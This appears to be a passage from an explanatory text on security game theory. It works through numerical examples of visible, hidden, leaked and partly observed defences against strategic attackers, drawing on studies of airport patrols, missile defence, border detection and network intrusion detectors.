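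Both results depend on an attacker who chooses how many strikes to pay for. An attacker who has a fixed number of strikes and only wants to do damage cannot gain from an added link, because whatever survives an attack is worth at least as much with the link as without it. In practice, networks often have too few links. Brown and colleagues point out that a supply chain trimmed to the lowest cost resembles a tree, in which breaking any link cuts something off. They note that a few alternative routes can fix this cheaply.

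Dziubiński and Goyal describe their simple measure of value as a first step. Counting connected nodes misses some effects of an attack on a power grid. Physical laws, rather than the operator, determine how current divides among the lines, so destroying a line removes a constraint as well as a path, and Brown and colleagues note that the grid may partly benefit. Alderson and colleagues criticise other studies for judging grids or the internet by such simple measures without testing them against the models engineers use. They write that the measures might be useful, "but we do not know".

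## When the attacker cannot see the protection

Hiding the protection makes the game simultaneous, so the attacker has to guess where it is. To gain from this secrecy, the defender must also place the protection at random. If a defender of the five assets has one protection and always gives it to A, the most valuable, an attacker who works this out will strike B, and the defender will still lose 8.

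### The best random defence

Let c_i be the coverage probability of asset i. A strike on it does expected damage of v_i(1 − c_i). As with partial protection, the best plan brings the most attractive assets down to a common level V. Each covered asset then has c_i = 1 − V/v_i, and the coverage probabilities have to add up to the number of protections k:

Σ (1 − V/v_i) = k, summed over the assets worth more than V.

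If n assets are in the sum, V equals n − k divided by the sum of their 1/v_i. The defender finds n by trial. Sharing one protection between A and B alone would give V = 4.44, but C is worth 6, so the attacker would strike C. With C included,

V = 2 / (1/10 + 1/8 + 1/6) ≈ 5.11,

and D, worth only 3, needs no cover. The defender protects A with probability 0.49, B with probability 0.36 and C with probability 0.15.

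The attacker has to be unpredictable too, since a defender who expected a strike on A would protect A and lose nothing. If the attacker strikes asset i with probability a_i, protecting it saves a_i v_i on average. The attacker makes this saving the same for all three assets, so that the defender has no reason to prefer one. The probabilities are therefore proportional to 1/v_i: 0.255 for A, 0.319 for B and 0.426 for C. The attacker strikes C most often, although C is the least valuable asset and a strike on any of the three has the same expected gain.

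The defender's plan keeps the expected loss at or below 5.11 whatever the attacker does. The attacker's plan keeps it at or above 5.11 whatever the defender does, because the expected loss would be 7.66 with no protection and one protection can reduce it by at most 2.55. Neither side can gain by changing its plan alone, and a pair of plans like this is a *Nash equilibrium*. The seesaw and the visible version of the five-asset game had no such pair. John von Neumann's *minimax theorem* of 1928 shows that a zero-sum game with a finite number of options on each side always has one if both sides may randomise.

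| Protections | Loss if the attacker sees the placement | Expected loss if it is hidden | Coverage probabilities of A, B, C, D, E |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 5.11 | 0.49, 0.36, 0.15, 0, 0 |
| 2 | 6 | 2.76 | 0.72, 0.66, 0.54, 0.08, 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 1.38 | 0.86, 0.83, 0.77, 0.54, 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.58 | 0.94, 0.93, 0.90, 0.81, 0.42 |

One hidden protection does better than two visible ones, and two hidden ones do better than three visible ones. Each added hidden protection also saves less than the one before (4.89, 2.35, 1.38, 0.80 and 0.58), so a planner adding them one at a time can safely stop at the first that isn't worth its price, which isn't safe with visible protections.

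The losses with hidden protection are averages, however. With one visible protection on A, the defender loses exactly 8. With one hidden protection, about 70 percent of attacks succeed, and in 13 percent of cases the attacker destroys A, for a loss of 10. The other 30 percent of attacks hit a protected target and fail, so the number of foiled attacks, which is useless for judging a visible defence, is somewhat informative about a hidden one.

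### Drawing the placement

Coverage probabilities are only useful if the defender can turn them into placements. This is always possible when each protection can go to any single asset, and Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2015), in *Security Games with Information Leakage*, mention a method called comb sampling. For two protections, the defender lays the four coverage probabilities end to end as segments of a line of length 2, picks a random point in the first half, and protects the assets at that point and one unit further on. No segment is longer than one unit, so the two points never fall on the same asset. In the example, this method protects A and B 38 percent of the time, A and C 34 percent, B and C 20 percent, and B and D 8 percent.

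Unequal costs can make the ideal coverage probabilities impossible to achieve. With A costing 3, the others 2 and a budget of 4, a defender who could buy fractions would cut the chance of a successful strike by 66 percent at A and 57 percent at B. No lottery over whole protections can cover A and B with those probabilities, because they add up to more than 1 and the defender can never afford both A and B. The defender does best by protecting A with probability 5/9 and B and C together with probability 4/9. The expected loss is then 4.44, which is lower than the 8 for the best visible placement but higher than the 3.40 for visible fractional protection.

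### Knowing the odds but not the draw

Now suppose that the attacker has learned the exact probabilities, 0.49, 0.36 and 0.15, through surveillance but doesn't know where the protection is today. A strike on A, B or C still gains 5.11 on average and a strike on D or E gains less, so the surveillance doesn't help the attacker. The defender could publish the probabilities without doing any worse. Conitzer (2016) explains in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* that in every two-player zero-sum game, the best random plan to announce is also the best one to keep secret, because both minimise the most that the opponent can gain.

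Conitzer points out that the defender keeps the whole benefit of randomising when announcing the probabilities, but loses it if the attacker sees the outcome of the draw. The difference between 8 and 5.11 is therefore how much worse off the defender is when the attacker can see where a protection that can't be divided has been placed.

If the defender can divide the protection, and each share given to an asset cuts the chance of a successful strike there by the same fraction, letting the attacker see the full allocation does not raise the expected loss. Expected damage is v_i(1 − x_i) when a share x_i of the protection goes to asset i, which is the same expression as before with shares in place of probabilities. Giving A, B and C visible shares of 0.49, 0.36 and 0.15 holds the expected loss to 5.11. So a defender with one guard might gain as much from splitting the guard's effort as from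 concealing it, if half a guard is really half as effective as a whole one. That may be roughly true of a patrol that walks past a door every few minutes, but it probably isn't true of a single bomb-sniffing dog.

### Commitment when the two sides want different things

The newspaper test becomes more interesting when the game isn't zero-sum. Take again the two assets that the defender values at 10 and 1 and the attacker at 6 and 5, and give the defender one guard who makes a strike worthless. In the equilibrium of the simultaneous game, the defender puts the guard at the first asset with probability 6/11 and at the second with probability 5/11, so a strike on either gains the attacker 2.73 on average. The attacker strikes the first asset with probability 1/11 and the second with probability 10/11, which leaves the defender indifferent about where to put the guard. The defender's expected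 loss is 0.91.

The defender does better if the attacker can see the probabilities, because the defender can then use them to steer the attack. Moving them slightly, to 0.55 and 0.45, makes the second asset strictly more attractive (2.75 against 2.70), so the attacker strikes it every time and the expected loss falls to 0.55. Von Stengel and Zamir (2010), in *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*, proved in general that a leader who commits to probabilities does at least as well as in any Nash equilibrium of the simultaneous game. They also proved this for the wider class of *correlated equilibria*, in which the players act on private signals from a common source. One way to see why is that the leader can always commit to the equilibrium plan itself, and would choose another plan only if it did better.

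The argument depends on what the attacker does when two targets are equally good, as they are at exactly 6/11 and 5/11. If the attacker then struck the first asset, the defender would lose 4.55 on average. Most models of this kind assume that the attacker breaks ties in the defender's favour, a solution called a *strong Stackelberg equilibrium*. That sounds implausible as psychology, but Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues (2011), in *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games*, point out that the defender can generally break the tie with a small shift, as 0.55 and 0.45 did. The assumption ensures that a best plan exists. Without it, the defender could always do slightly better by moving closer to 6/11, but choosing exactly 6/11 would risk a strike on the first asset.

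Announcing probabilities does not commit the defender to them. Once the attacker is certain to strike the second asset, the defender would prefer to keep the guard there every day, and an attacker who suspected this would strike the first asset instead. The attacker therefore has to believe the commitment, and in practice a long record of visible patrols may make it believable.

As with partial protection, the gain depends on knowing what the attacker wants. If the guard is at the first asset with probability 10/11, the defender loses 0.91 on average whichever asset is struck, so no attacker can inflict a higher average loss, whatever the attacker values or sees. The defender expects the same loss in the equilibrium of the simultaneous game, but there the figure depends on the attacker behaving as predicted. This cautious plan therefore gives up nothing against an attacker who can't watch.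 Against one who can, it gives up 0.36 and removes the risk of losing 4.55. A defender would need to be quite sure of the attacker's values to prefer guard probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45.

### When it is unclear whether the attacker is watching

Attackers may not bother with surveillance, especially if the guards are undercover and there is no insider to ask. Korzhyk and colleagues showed that, in a large class of security games, a defender who is unsure whether the attacker is watching doesn't have to choose between the plan for a watched game and the plan for a simultaneous one.

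They first proved that in the simultaneous game the defender should cover targets as if the attacker's gains were the defender's losses, even when they are not. The defender's probabilities must leave the attacker with no preferred target, and this depends only on the attacker's values. The defender's own values determine how often the attacker strikes each target, which is inversely proportional to what protecting that target would save. They then proved that the best plan to commit to publicly is also an equilibrium plan of the simultaneous game, if the attacker strikes once and any patrol that can cover a group of targets can also cover just part of it. In the two-asset example, the defender's best probabilities are 6/11 and 5/11 in both games.

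The condition about groups fails for air marshals, who fly out on one flight and back on another. In an example from Korzhyk and colleagues, one team can cover either of two pairs of flights. In the first pair, the attacker gains 5 from striking flight 1 if it has no marshals and 2 if it does. For flight 2, the gains are 4 and 3. The attacker never wants to strike the other pair. The defender scores between 9 and 10 if the attacker strikes flight 1, but −2 or −3 if the attacker strikes flight 2. If the attacker is watching, the defender should cover the first pair only half the time and send the team to the other pair the rest of the time, because more cover on the first pair would drive the attacker from flight 1 to flight 2. The defender then scores 9.5. If the attacker isn't watching, the cover can't influence the attacker's choice, so the defender covers the first pair every time, the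 attacker strikes flight 2, and the defender scores −2.

In principle a marshal could restore the condition by travelling as an ordinary passenger on one leg. But the marshal would have to promise not to intervene in a hijacking on that leg, and the attacker would have to believe the promise.

When the attacker can make several strikes at once, the defender's best plan can also depend on whether the attacker can see the defence. Suppose the defender has one guard, the attacker has two strikes, and there are three targets, one of them more sensitive than the others. The defender loses 11 from a strike on the sensitive target without a guard and 10 with one. At each of the other two, the defender loses 3 without a guard and nothing with one. The attacker gains 3 from striking the sensitive target without a guard and 1 with one, and gains 2 from striking either of the others without a guard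 and nothing with one. If the attacker is watching, the defender should guard the sensitive target two thirds of the time, which is just enough to send both strikes elsewhere, for an expected loss of 5. In the simultaneous game, the guard can't influence where the attacker strikes, and it reduces the loss from a strike by only 1 at the sensitive target, compared with 3 at the others. The defender therefore never guards the sensitive target, the attacker always strikes it, and the expected loss is 12.5.

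In this example, one mistake is much worse than the other. If the defender plans for a watching attacker, but the attacker does not watch and strikes as the simultaneous game predicts, the expected loss is 12.83 instead of 12.5. If the defender uses the other plan and the attacker is watching, the loss is 12.5 instead of 5. On these numbers, the defender should plan for a watching attacker if the chance of facing one is more than about 4 percent.

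Korzhyk and colleagues also measured how often the plan for a watching attacker fails to be an equilibrium plan of the simultaneous game, using 1,000 random games with ten targets for each combination of settings. When the attacker had one strike and each patrol had to cover two or three targets, this happened in fewer than 6 percent of games, and in none once there were enough possible patrols. With two or three strikes, it happened often. In zero-sum games, the two plans always coincide.

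The best random commitment is also much easier to compute than a Nash equilibrium in a general two-player game. Computer scientists know no method for finding a Nash equilibrium that is fast in every case. Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm were the first to study how hard the best random commitment is to compute. As Conitzer describes the method, for each move the follower might make, the leader uses a linear program to find the best probabilities that would make that move a best response, and then keeps the best of the results. With two assets, this takes two small programs. The defender's smallest possible loss is 4.55 if the attacker is to strike the first asset and 0.55 if the attacker is to strike the second.

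### Random schedules in use

Several American agencies have used these methods. At Los Angeles International Airport, police use a program called ARMOR to schedule checkpoints on the roads to the terminals and to choose which terminals bomb-sniffing dogs patrol. Yin, Korzhyk and colleagues (2010) date its use there to 2007. The Federal Air Marshals have used a similar program, IRIS, to assign marshals to flights, and by 2011 the Transportation Security Administration was testing another, GUARDS, for possible use at more than 400 airports. According to Xu and colleagues, all the deployed systems assume that the attacker knows the probabilities but can't see any part of the day's draw.

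This assumption fits the setting better than either extreme. Someone who watches an airport for a few weeks can learn how often there is a checkpoint on each road, but not where tomorrow's will be. The assumption also requires less of the attacker than a simultaneous game does. Korzhyk and colleagues observe that an attacker who sees the probabilities doesn't need to know what the defender values, while one who sees nothing has to work out the defender's plan from those values.

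The deployments show that police and marshals can run such schedules day after day, under constraints on shifts and flights, but they are weak evidence that the schedules reduce attacks. Attacks on any one airport are so rare that we would learn little from even a decade without one, and there is no record of the attackers who were deterred.

In computer security, the defender can move the target instead of the guard. *Spatial-Temporal Moving Target Defense* (Li, Shen and Zheng, 2020) considers a defender who keeps switching a system between configurations, such as different operating systems or programming languages, so that an attacker's preparations are wasted. The attacker learns the switching probabilities by probing, and learns the last configuration but not the current one. The problem differs from the airport one in two ways. Each switch causes the defender some loss, which depends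 on the old and new configurations, so the defender can't just draw a new one every minute. Attacks also take time, and an attacker gains only if the attack finishes before the next switch. The defender therefore chooses when to switch as well as where to, and may use different probabilities depending on the current configuration. The resulting plans did better than earlier ones in a computer experiment that used data from the American government's database of software vulnerabilities but had no live attackers.

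### Missile defence against a fooled attacker

Brown and colleagues used JOINT DEFENDER to measure the value of secrecy, with a method unlike these random plans. In the harder of their two North Korean scenarios, the attacker can fire up to three missiles of each type from each launch site and aim up to ten missiles at each of twelve targets. The defender has two cruisers, a destroyer and two land batteries.

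| What the attacker can see | Expected damage, known launch sites | Expected damage, missiles moved in secret |
|---|---|---|
| (no defence at all) | 829.9 | 829.9 |
| positions and planned interceptions | 456.1 | 458.1 |
| positions only | 394.4 | 394.4 |
| positions of the land batteries only | 355.5 | 394.7 |
| nothing | 152.2 | 152.2 |

In the last row of the table, secrecy cuts the damage by two thirds, from 456.1 to 152.2, but Brown and colleagues call this a best case. They first work out the attack that would do the most damage if the visible defences were the only ones. They then hold that attack fixed and let the defender arrange the hidden ships and interceptors to meet it. This assumes that the attacker doesn't suspect hidden defences and that the defender knows exactly which missiles are coming. A real defender who hid everything wouldn't know which missiles were coming, and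 an attacker who saw no interceptors might suspect that some were hidden.

In the five-asset example, an attacker who believes that nothing is protected strikes A. A defender who foresees this protects A and loses nothing, so the method gives a value of 8 for hiding one protection. If the attacker knows that one asset is protected but not which one, the defender loses 5.11, and secrecy is worth only 2.89.

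In a zero-sum game, the attacker could always launch the attack that the fooled attacker chose, and even a defender who prepared for exactly that attack would face expected damage of 152.2. The expected damage in an equilibrium with a wholly hidden defence therefore can't be lower than that. It can't be above 456.1 either, because the defender could use the visible plan in secret. The true value of secrecy in this scenario is therefore somewhere between 0 and 303.9.

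In a smaller case from the same study, two missiles threaten two equally valuable targets, and the defender has two perfect interceptors. An attacker who can see which target each interceptor will defend can always destroy at least one target, by sending both missiles to a target with one interceptor or one missile to a target with none. Brown and colleagues note that if each side's plan is hidden from the other, the defender has some chance of losing neither. Solving that game shows that the defender should choose with equal probability among three plans: one interceptor for each target, both for the first, or both for the second. The attacker should divide the missiles in the same way. The defender then keeps both targets a third of the time, and the expected loss is two thirds of a target. An attacker deceived about the defence would send one missile to each target and destroy neither.

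The improvement from 456.1 to 394.4 in the table comes not from secrecy but from letting the defender assign interceptors after the attack has begun, as would happen in a real engagement. The attacker couldn't see those assignments in advance because the defender wouldn't have made them yet. But the calculation again holds the attack fixed at the one that is best against the planned interceptions, so an attacker who expected the defender to reassign interceptors might do more damage than 394.4.

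In the easier scenario, with at most one missile per target, the whole gain comes from assigning interceptors late. Expected damage is 103.0 with no defence and 22.7 if the attacker sees everything. It falls to 1.0 if the attacker sees the positions but not the assignments, and hiding the positions as well leaves it at 1.0.

The attacker's secrecy can also cancel out the benefit of the defender's. Hiding the ships saves 38.9 if the missiles are where the defender expects them, but nothing if the attacker has secretly moved some, because the defender has then placed the ships to meet an attack from the wrong sites.

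### The border at Yuma

The same team studied how the border patrol, as defender, could catch infiltrators crossing from Mexico into the United States near Yuma, Arizona. The map is a network of roads and footpaths, and each stretch has a probability that someone using it goes unnoticed. The infiltrator takes the route with the highest product of these probabilities. The patrol spends a limited budget on sensors, patrols and checkpoints to make that product as small as possible. Taking logarithms turns the products into sums, so the infiltrator's problem becomes finding the shortest route, and the patrol can use the dual of a linear program, as in the subway model.

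With no improvements, the attacker's best route runs through downtown Yuma, and the chance of detection is 0.04. Adding two checkpoints, a remote observation post, two road patrols, a helicopter and sensors on up to 15 stretches of road, all visible to the attacker, raises the chance to 0.11. Using only a hidden sensor field and two surprise roadblocks instead raises it to 0.6.

The large apparent gain from secrecy, achieved with far less equipment, depends on infiltrators not suspecting a trap. The 0.6 is the chance of catching someone who takes the downtown route because it used to be the safest, and the hidden equipment is placed to catch that person. Brown and colleagues say that infiltrators will eventually catch on, and that the theory of zero-sum games may then be needed. They also put little trust in the absolute figures, though they find the comparisons plausible.

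As a rough illustration of that theory, suppose several routes were as safe as the downtown one, and the patrol picked one of them at random each night for its hidden equipment. With four such routes, an infiltrator who knew all this would have a (0.6 + 3 × 0.04)/4 = 0.18 chance of being detected. With eight routes the chance would be 0.11, no better than with the visible equipment.

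## When the attacker sees only part of the protection

Many attackers know more than the odds of each guard placement but don't know the full placement for the day. An insider may tell them whether one terminal has a guard today, or they may have drawn conclusions from a few days of watching.

### When one asset's status leaks

Suppose assets X and Y are worth 10 each, and each has its own guard, who works on any given day with probability one half. An attacker who knows only this expects to gain 5 from striking either asset. Now suppose the attacker also learns whether X's guard is working today. If exactly one guard works each day, the attacker always knows which asset is open, and the loss is 10. If the defender tosses a separate coin for each guard, the attacker strikes X when its guard is off and otherwise strikes Y, which is open half the time, so the average loss is 7.5. If one toss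 decides for both guards, the assets are either both guarded or both open, so knowing about X doesn't help the attacker choose a target, and the average loss is still 5.

The coverage probabilities are one half under all three rotas, so the loss now depends on how much the attacker can learn about the other assets from the status of one. A defender with a fixed number of guards cannot use a single coin toss to send them all to work or all home, because placing a guard at one asset always leaves another without one.

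In the five-asset example with two hidden protections, the expected loss is 2.76 without a leak. If the attacker can see whether A is protected, the expected loss from the comb-sampling plan, which pairs A only with B or C, doubles to 5.52, not far below the 6 for two visible protections. On 28 percent of days A is open, and the attacker strikes it, causing a loss of 10. On the other days the attacker knows that the second protection is at B or C, and strikes B, which is open on 48 percent of those days.

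Drawing different pairs with the same coverage probabilities would reduce the loss only to 5.24. The defender does much better by protecting A every day and hiding only the second protection, which goes to B with probability 0.57 and to C with probability 0.43. The attacker then learns nothing from looking at A, and the expected loss is 3.43. This plan is better than the original if the chance of a leak at A is above about 24 percent.

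Xu and colleagues give an example with four targets and two protections in which the choice of pairs matters more. The defender gains when the attacker hits a protected target and loses when the target is unprotected. Without a leak, the best plan scores 0. If the attacker learns whether the first target is protected, one way of drawing the pairs scores −4/3, while another that protects each target with the same probability scores −8/9. The best plan with this leak scores −1/3, and it also protects the first target every day.

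To find the best plan in general, they add a variable for each pair of assets. In the notation used here, let m_ij be the probability that the defender protects both i and j. If the attacker learns the status of asset i, the expected loss is

max over j of v_j (c_i − m_ij) + max over j of v_j (1 − c_i − c_j + m_ij).

c_i − m_ij is the chance that i is protected and j is not, and the second bracket is the chance that neither is protected. The defender weights these losses by the chance of each leak, adds the loss when nothing leaks, and uses a linear program to minimise the total.

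The m_ij must come from an actual lottery over placements, which is difficult because 20 assets with 10 protections allow 184,756 placements. The program therefore starts with a few placements and repeatedly looks for another that would improve the plan. Xu and colleagues proved that this search is NP-hard, because it amounts to finding the k points in a network with the most links among them. The search is manageable if only a few assets can leak, because the computer can try every combination of protections on those assets and assign the remaining protections by a simple ranking of the others.

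They also tried a remedy that takes less computation. It keeps the coverage probabilities from the game without leaks but makes it harder to predict which assets are protected together. Comb sampling uses at most one more placement than there are assets, so seeing whether one asset is protected can reveal a lot about the others. Shuffling the order of the assets before each draw spreads the probability over far more placements.

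In simulated games with 20 assets and 10 protections, the best plan lost about half as much to leaks as ordinary comb sampling did. With payoffs from Los Angeles airport, it lost about 65 percent as much. When any asset could leak, shuffling did almost as well as the best plan and took seconds to compute instead of about three minutes. When only five assets could leak, the best plan was clearly better and lost little compared with a game without leaks. These results assume that only one asset leaks at a time.

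It also assumes that a strike takes no time. If a strike takes an hour, the patrol's position during that hour matters more to the attacker than its position now. *Adversarial patrolling games* (Vorobeychik, An and Tambe, 2012) studies attackers who see the defender's current position and use it to predict the next moves. Seeing the current position doesn't help such an attacker if the patrol picks each stop at random, regardless of where it is now, and can reach any asset before the strike is over.

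### Watching for a few days

An attacker who watches forever learns the probabilities but not today's draw, so the loss is again 5.11, as for one hidden protection. *Security Games with Limited Surveillance*, by An, Kempe and colleagues, models an attacker who stops watching sooner. This attacker starts with a belief about the defender's lottery, sees the whole placement on a limited number of days, updates the belief by Bayes' rule and strikes the asset that then looks best. The defender knows the starting belief and the number of days.

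In the simplest version, the attacker begins with no idea which placements are more likely. With one guard and n assets, an attacker who has watched for τ days and seen the guard at asset i on o_i of them believes that the guard will be there with probability

(o_i + 1) / (τ + n).

The table below shows the best plans for the five assets. After a single day with the guard at A, A and B look equally good to the attacker, and we assume the attacker then strikes B.

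| Days watched | Guard at A | Guard at B | Guard at C | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0 | 4.44 |
| 2 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0 | 4.22 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0 | 3.89 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 | 4.38 |
| knows the odds | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.15 | 5.11 |

An attacker who has seen nothing strikes A, so the defender guards A. The longer the attacker watches, the more widely the defender has to spread the guard. C needs no guard for the first seven days, because nothing the attacker can see in that time would make C look like the best target.

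However, the defender's loss doesn't always rise as the attacker watches for longer. It is lower against three days of watching than against one. After three days, the attacker goes to B only if the guard was at A every day, while after four, three days at A are enough. The defender can exploit such thresholds. An and colleagues found the same effect with two targets worth 1 and 0.99, where the expected loss is about 0.50 after one observation and 0.47 after two.

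These gains come from the attacker's mistakes. By following its equilibrium plan from the hidden game, the attacker would secure 5.11 without any watching. The plans for one to four days also leave C unprotected, so a better-informed attacker could take 6 there, and the defender could lose 8 under the plan for zero days.

An and colleagues tested what happens when the defender misjudges how many days the attacker has watched, using random games with five targets, one guard and payoffs between −100 and 100. A defender who planned for one day of watching scored 41 points less than with the right plan if the attacker had watched for ten, and one who planned for ten days scored 21 points less if the attacker had watched for one. A defender who assumed unlimited watching, so that the attacker knew the odds, lost 49 points if the attacker had watched for one day and 26 if the attacker had watched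 for ten. Overestimating the attacker's knowledge was usually the safer mistake, but assuming unlimited watching still lowered the score considerably.

The size of that last penalty depended largely on how slowly the simulated attacker learned. In the standard setting, the attacker's starting belief that all five placements were equally likely carried as much weight as 55 days of observation, so ten days of watching barely shifted it. The defender would have less to exploit if the attacker learned faster. In practice, the defender would also have to guess the attacker's starting belief, which is harder to learn from intelligence reports than the length of a surveillance operation.

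### A sighting that may be wrong

An attacker may also see the whole defence but occasionally misread it. In 1995 the economist Kyle Bagwell argued that even a tiny chance of such an error can remove the advantage of moving first. His argument applies to games in which a visible commitment changes what the other side wants to do, as when a defence deters an attack.

Suppose an asset is worth 10 to the defender. Protection costs 3, reduces an attack's expected damage from 10 to 8, and makes attacking unprofitable for the attacker. Each cell gives the defender's total loss, then the attacker's gain.

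| | Attack | Stay away |
|---|---|---|
| Protect | 11, −1 | 3, 0 |
| Leave open | 10, 2 | 0, 0 |

If the attacker sees the defender's choice perfectly, the defender protects the asset, the attacker stays away, and the defender loses 3. If the attacker sees nothing, the defender is better off leaving the asset open whatever the attacker does, so the attacker strikes and the defender loses 10.

Now suppose the attacker's view is wrong 1 percent of the time, and both sides expect the defender to protect the asset with certainty. An attacker who sees an open asset will conclude that the view is wrong and stay away. Since the attacker stays away whatever the view shows, the defender can save 3 by leaving the asset open, so certain protection is not an equilibrium. The only equilibrium without randomising is the one from the hidden game, in which the defender leaves the asset open and the attacker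 strikes. The same holds even if the error rate is one in a million.

Eric van Damme and Sjaak Hurkens replied in 1997 that the advantage survives if the players may randomise. In one equilibrium of this example, the defender protects the asset 99.5 percent of the time. An attacker who sees protection stays away, and one who sees an open asset strikes with probability 0.31. The attacker can now learn from seeing an open asset, because there is a one in three chance that the defender really left it open. At those odds the attacker is indifferent about striking, and the risk of a strike makes the defender indifferent between protecting the asset and leaving it open. The defender's expected loss is 3.02, and it approaches 3 as the error rate shrinks.

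Van Damme and Hurkens showed that such an equilibrium, close to the outcome with perfect observation, exists in general. The example also has a third equilibrium, in which the defender protects the asset about 2 percent of the time and loses almost 10. The disagreement is therefore about which equilibrium the players would reach, and van Damme and Hurkens gave a theoretical argument for the one in which the defender keeps the advantage.

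Bagwell's result depends on the attacker being so sure of what the defender will do that seeing an open asset doesn't change the attacker's decision. If the attacker misreads the defence 1 percent of the time, even a 1 percent suspicion that the defender has skipped the protection is enough to make the attacker strike on seeing an open asset. That gives the defender a reason to pay for the protection.

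In a zero-sum game, slight noise has only a slight effect, and it helps the defender. Suppose there are just two assets, A worth 10 and B worth 8, and one guard, whose position the attacker misreads with probability ε. The defender's best plan leads to an expected loss of

80(1 − ε) / (10 − 2ε).

The defender's expected loss is 8 if the attacker sees perfectly, 7.94 with an error rate of 1 percent, 7.35 with 10 percent, and 4.44 with 50 percent, when looking is no better than guessing. To benefit from the errors, the defender has to send the guard to B occasionally (about 8 percent of the time if the error rate is 10 percent). Otherwise the attacker would know that any sighting at B was a mistake.

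### Detectors in networks

Two papers from 2026 compare attackers with different knowledge of where a network's detectors are. *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Stealthy Intrusion Defense against MDP-Based Attackers* (Kouam and Rass, 2026) models an intruder who is already inside a computer network and moves step by step towards a valuable machine. The defender places a limited number of detectors without knowing where the intruder is. The intruder has until the defender's next inspection, which comes at a random time, so longer routes are less likely to succeed. At the speeds used in the paper's tests, the chance of completing n steps before the inspection is (2/3)^n.

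One version of the intruder sees the detectors. A second, blind version assumes that every node is equally likely to have one. A third has beliefs that vary at random around a pattern, which the defender may have encouraged by deception.

Kouam and Rass's six-node example shows how much an intruder gains by seeing the detector. Two short routes to the target each succeed with probability 0.80 if the intruder avoids detection, and a longer one succeeds with probability 0.35. The defender has one detector. An intruder who sees it takes a short route without it and succeeds with probability 0.80. For an intruder who has only beliefs about where it is, Kouam and Rass report 0.60, the average over the four places it might be. Their calculation sends this intruder down the route that seems better protected, which must be a slip, but the figures don't change because the two short routes are alike.

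However, 0.60 isn't the value of hiding the detector. A defender who knew which short route the intruder would take could put the detector there and cut the intruder's chance of success to zero. If the intruder reasons as well as the defender does, the defender can toss a coin to choose between the two short routes, which limits the intruder's chance of success to 0.40. Kouam and Rass exclude this kind of plan by considering only fixed placements, which they think real administrators find easier to carry out. As in the missile-defence calculations, their blind intruder follows a predictable route and doesn't suspect that the defender has predicted it.

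They then applied the model to three attack graphs, which are maps of the ways an intruder could move through a system. On the 16-node graph for a warehouse robot, all three intruders led to the same placements and the same chances of success. Knowing where the detector was didn't help an intruder, because most entry points have only one practical route to a given target, and one node lies on every route from the first entry point to three of the four targets.

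On a 33-node graph of a deliberately insecure web application, which offers many alternative routes, the best detector placements depended on what the intruder knew. With five detectors, the best placement cut the intruder's chance of success to 0.09, compared with 0.275 for a defender who guarded only the shortest route. That threefold difference measures the value of careful placement, not the value of secrecy.

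*Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) models a defender who places sensors on the links of a network, subject to limits on cost, computing capacity and false alarms. The attacker may send intruders to several targets at once, or to none. The paper compares an attacker who sees the sensors, one who knows only the probabilities of their placement, and one who moves at the same time as the defender.

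In the smallest example, two separate routes lead to two targets, and the defender has one perfect sensor. An undetected intrusion gives the attacker 3 and the defender −1, while a detected one gives the attacker −1 and the defender 1. An attacker who sees the sensor uses only the other route, so the attacker scores 3 and the defender −1. If the defender hides the sensor and places it by coin toss, each route is worth 1 on average to the attacker, who therefore uses both. The attacker then scores 2 and the defender 0. Hiding the sensor doubles the number of intrusions, but the defender is still better off because it catches one of them every time.

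Hiding the draw also makes the attacker's planning harder. An attacker who sees the sensors can find the best route with a standard shortest-path method, as the infiltrator at Yuma could. Lin and colleagues proved that finding the best route against a random placement is NP-hard, even with only one target. The difficulty comes from the same kind of correlation that made leaks dangerous.

For example, suppose the attacker must pass through two stages and can go left or right at each. On half of all days, the defender leaves both left branches open and blocks both right ones, and on the other days it does the reverse. Left-left and right-right each succeed half the time, and the mixed routes never do. But every branch is open half the time, so an attacker who knows only the coverage probabilities would give every route a one in four chance.

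In test networks small enough for a computer to check every route, attackers who considered only routes that were best against some single placement of the defences missed the best route in 46 percent of cases. A broader search found it 99 percent of the time, so the difficulty of finding the best route gives the defender little extra protection in networks of that size.

In all three small networks that Lin and colleagues built to check their results, a defender with a visible, fixed sensor placement would have gained by moving the sensors after learning the attacker's choice. By Bagwell's result, such a placement would not be an equilibrium if the attacker's view of it were even slightly noisy.

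## What each side does not know about the other

Even when the attacker can see every guard and barrier, the defender may not know which target the attacker wants most. The defender may also have private information, such as which sites are weak. In either case information is incomplete, and the side that lacks a fact has to plan using probabilities.

### A defender who does not know what the attacker wants

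Bier, Oliveros and Samuelson built their model around two assets. The defender loses d_i if a strike on asset i succeeds, and the attacker gains a_i. The attacker knows both gains, while the defender knows only how likely each pair of gains is. The defender's spending sets the chances of success, p_1 and p_2. The attacker sees these and strikes asset 1 if a_1p_1 is larger than a_2p_2, and asset 2 otherwise. If q is the probability that the attacker prefers asset 1, the defender's expected loss is

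q d_1 p_1 + (1 − q) d_2 p_2.

Protection works in two ways here, because it lowers the chance of success and also changes q.

Take assets A and D from the five-asset example, worth 10 and 3 to the defender. Suppose the attacker's gains from the two are independent, and each is equally likely to be any amount from 0 to 1. If A is at least as well protected as D, the attacker strikes A with probability p_A/(2p_D).

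| Chance of success at A | Chance of success at D | Share of attacks on A | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 6.50 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 75% | 7.88 |
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 10.00 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 25% | 3.50 |
| 0.15 | 1 | 7.5% | 2.89 |
| 0 | 1 | 0% | 3.00 |

Protecting D alone raises the loss at every step, even if the protection is free, because it sends more attacks to A. Bier criticized federal spending on low-risk places for the same reason.

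Protecting A helps at first, but A can become "too secure". Lowering p_A reduces the damage from strikes on A but makes some attackers switch to D. As p_A approaches zero, the reduction in damage shrinks because few attackers still strike A. The switching doesn't slow, and each switch hurts the defender once a strike on D does more expected damage than a strike on A. With D unprotected, the loss is 5p_A² − 1.5p_A + 3, which is lowest at p_A = 0.15. Bier and her co-authors found that every asset, however important, has some level of protection that is excessive compared with that of the others. When both sides value the assets alike, the attacker chooses the strike with the larger expected damage, so extra protection for A may be useless but cannot increase the loss.

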